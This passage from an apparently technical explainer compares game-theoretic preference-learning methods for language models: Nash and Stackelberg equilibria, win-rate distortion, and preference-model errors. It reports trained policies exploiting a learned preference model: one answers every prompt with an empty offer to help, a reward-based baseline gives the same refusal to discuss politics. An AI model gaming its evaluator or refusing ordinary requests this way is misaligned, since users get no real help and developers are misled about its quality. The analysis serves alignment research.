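The ordinary preference game, with Ψ(t) = t, meets both conditions. So does the game with log-odds payoffs, Ψ(t) = log[t/(1 − t)], which extends the usual RLHF objective to preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

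A learned preference model can break the second condition. Shi and colleagues treat such a model as a distorted version of people's preferences, and point out that several models in use don't guarantee that the two probabilities for a pair add up to one. For example, add a response D to the three-response cycle, and let it win 49% of its comparisons with each of the others. The Smith set is A, B and C. Now suppose that a judge scores a 90% preference as 70%, a 10% preference as 10%, and a 49% preference as 48%. The uniform policy over A, B and C then scores 43% against each of those three, while "always answer D" scores at least 48% against everything. The solution is therefore to always answer D, even though D loses to every other response. Developers can make the two probabilities add up to one by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

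Preference matching tests how a method treats minorities, while Smith consistency protects majorities. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the preference-matching policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its score. When 51% of people prefer A to B, this policy chooses A 51% of the time, whereas the original equilibrium always chooses A.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth choice of Ψ makes the equilibrium match preferences in general. The proof covers any payoff that depends smoothly on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. They find a game that works if the payoff may depend on that number, but nobody knows the number for text.

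The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium of a game with log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and β = 1 is exactly the preference-matching policy. This is little help for language models, because a uniform reference policy is impractical for them. Matching also isn't always desirable. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time. The result matters more for questions on which people reasonably differ.

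Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, identify a practical drawback of ignoring minorities when a user can ask for k responses and keep the best. If the policy always gives the majority's favourite, the extra responses are copies of the first. They prove that, for any k, there are cases in which the equilibrium of the ordinary preference game can't guarantee a win rate more than slightly above one half. They propose instead a game with k + 1 players, each rewarded when its response beats those of all the others. Sampling k times from the game's symmetric equilibrium guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any policy that gives one response, or 75% for three samples, and no method can guarantee more in general. Cai and Zheng also prove last-iterate convergence for a related two-player game, so the convergence theory isn't limited to the ordinary preference game.

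### How bad a losing answer is

A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss. A policy that gives dangerous answers to 1% of prompts and slightly better answers than its rival to the rest could win 99% of comparisons. Developers can limit this risk by scoring harm separately, as in Safe RLHF, but faster convergence to the equilibrium does not limit it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose by learning from comparisons. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses according to a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are those utilities multiplied by s. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

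Noisy choices carry some information about how strong preferences are, because people with a weak preference often pick the response they like less. But the logistic function flattens out, so strong and very strong preferences look alike. Suppose s = 10, 60% of people have a utility of 0.3 for A and 0 for B, and the other 40% have 0 for A and 1 for B. A wins 57% of comparisons, so the policy at the original equilibrium always answers A. A's average utility is 0.18, compared with 0.40 for B.

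Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. At s = 10, that means a method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility. Their result for the preference game is a strong reply to the objection, because the game's equilibrium attains this lower bound, even when a limit on the KL divergence keeps both players' policies near the reference policy. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about s without such a limit. With one, their distortion can be exponential in s or even unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. So the equilibrium can be a poor policy, but no other method can give a better worst-case guarantee with this kind of data.

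### The Stackelberg alternative

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the game sequential. A leader gives a response, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one, so the leader learns to give responses that are hard to improve on. They give several reasons for this design. An equilibrium of the simultaneous game may have to randomise, which is undesirable in applications that need consistent answers. The follower also has an easier learning problem, because it responds to a known answer instead of an opponent that keeps changing. Finally, users who dislike the first answer can ask for a revision.

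Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. The leader always answers A and the follower replies with C. If a user keeps asking for revisions, the follower goes through the cycle, so everyone sees their favourite within three answers. With equal population shares, three independent samples from the original equilibrium would include a given user's favourite only 70% of the time.

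Unlike the original equilibrium, the leader is exploitable, so a developer who deployed it alone would lose the property that makes that equilibrium attractive. In the example, "always answer C" beats the leader 60% of the time, a duality gap of 0.2. The leader is still the least exploitable of the policies that always give the same response.

In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their preference model treats the five attributes as voters, each with its own learned score. The leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons, while the follower beat Nash-MD in 59.4% and the leader's answers in 60.5%. The follower's advantage over Nash-MD disappeared in larger models. With 3 billion parameters, Nash-MD beat the leader 63.8% of the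 time and roughly tied with the follower, although the leader was still improving when training stopped.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge, the follower had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. But the follower satisfied checkable instructions on 61.9% of prompts, down from 67.5% for the starting model.

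The experiments also provide some of the best evidence on how common cycles are. Pásztor and colleagues collected 20 responses from four models for each test prompt. The preference model's pairwise comparisons of these responses contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. Some of these cycles may reflect errors in the five learned scores, and others may involve only poor responses.

Their algorithm has only an average-iterate guarantee, and they leave last-iterate convergence as an open problem. With KL penalties and a tabular policy, a developer could avoid this problem by training the follower first and then freezing it. This works because, as their proof shows, the follower's best reply to an answer doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that answer. The leader would then be trained against a fixed score, as in RLHF, so its policy couldn't cycle. The difficulty comes from training both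 at once, which they do with a single network to save memory.

### Errors in the preference model

Training usually relies on a learned preference model, so the policy converges to an equilibrium of that model's preferences. If every learned preference probability is within ε of the true one, the true duality gap exceeds the learned one by at most 2ε. For this bound to hold, ε must cover every pair of responses, including those with unusual responses, where training tends to exploit the model's errors.

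Pásztor and colleagues report a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which the preference model rated the trained policy's answers above the starting model's in 85% of comparisons, the highest figure among five settings. But the policy had learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty offer to help if the user provided more information.

They attribute this to overfitting on verbosity and complexity, for which lower ratings count as better. That can't be the whole explanation, because those two attributes account for only two of the five votes. Even if the empty answers won every comparison on both, they must have won at least 75% on average for correctness, helpfulness and coherence to reach 85% overall. The learned scores for those three attributes were therefore badly wrong about these answers. In validation, they had agreed with human ratings only 59–61% of the time.

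Convergence can't reveal that a preference model misrepresents people's preferences, because the duality gap is calculated from the same model. Suppose the model gives an empty answer an 80% chance of beating each alternative, while people prefer each alternative to it 90% of the time. A policy that always gives the empty answer has a duality gap of zero under the model and 0.8 under people's preferences. The choice of algorithm wouldn't matter much, since even plain self-play with small steps converges to a response that beats every other.

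Munos and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer such problems with preference models than with reward models. Optimising preferences directly may avoid reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. A preference model also takes both responses as input, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its output doesn't depend on which policy generated them. Developers can then keep the model and add to it across rounds of data collection, whereas a reward model would need complete retraining. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the learned preferences may still depend on where the data came from.

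Pásztor and colleagues' experiments partly support the first reason. Their reward-based baseline also failed, answering every prompt with the same refusal to discuss politics, while Nash-MD's answers remained varied. But the run with the empty answers optimised preferences directly, which did not prevent the exploit.

Shi and colleagues' more precise reply is that if a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium selects it as long as the preference model predicts the majority's choice in every pair, however wrong its probabilities are. Small errors can therefore reverse only close comparisons, where the wrong choice does little harm. This result doesn't cover the empty answers, where the model presumably predicted the wrong choice. It also applies only to the original equilibrium, because with a KL penalty the size of each preference matters too.

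Having people compare the final model with the starting model would have exposed the empty answers immediately. A second preference model trained on different data might also have exposed them, although two models can share the same errors. Neither test helps if the raters can't see a flaw. If people can't tell sound code from code with a hidden bug, each wins half the time, and the two are interchangeable in the preference game.

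### What the guarantee would rule out

Language-model training does not meet the theorems' conditions, such as exact updates and enough steps. The researchers who propose these methods are often careful about this. Munos and colleagues say their experiments illustrate how to implement the approach, not that it is better. Pásztor and colleagues note that the structure behind their average-iterate guarantee may not hold when a neural network replaces a table of probabilities.

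Even if training met every condition, a last-iterate guarantee would rule out only some of the ways in which a deployed model can fail:

| Problem | Ruled out? | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour depends on when training stopped | Yes, once the divergence from a fixed equilibrium is small | Compare how often successive checkpoints give each kind of answer |
| Another policy beats the final one on the training prompts | Yes, under the training preferences, apart from any bias due to a KL penalty | Train an opponent against the frozen model |
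| The preference model rewards bad answers | No | Have people compare the final model with the starting model |
| Rare losing answers are dangerous | No | Measure harm separately |
| The model behaves badly on other prompts | No | Test it on new prompts, including hostile ones |

The limit in the last row applies even on the training distribution, because the duality gap is an average over prompts. An average gap of 0.01 can include a gap of 1 on 1% of prompts, where some rival would win every comparison. The tabular theorems don't cover prompts that never occur in training, because a tabular policy has separate parameters for each prompt. A neural network does carry behaviour over to new prompts, but a faster convergence rate doesn't show how well it generalises.

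One way to extend the guarantee is to make the prompts part of the game. Cai and colleagues describe methods in which an attacker writes prompts that provoke bad answers while a defender learns to handle them, and argue that this generates difficult cases that standard training may miss. At equilibrium, no available attack strategy would do better against the defender than the one the attacker already uses. This is closer to what a safety team wants, but the guarantee still covers only the prompts the attacker can write and depends on a judge that recognises a bad answer.
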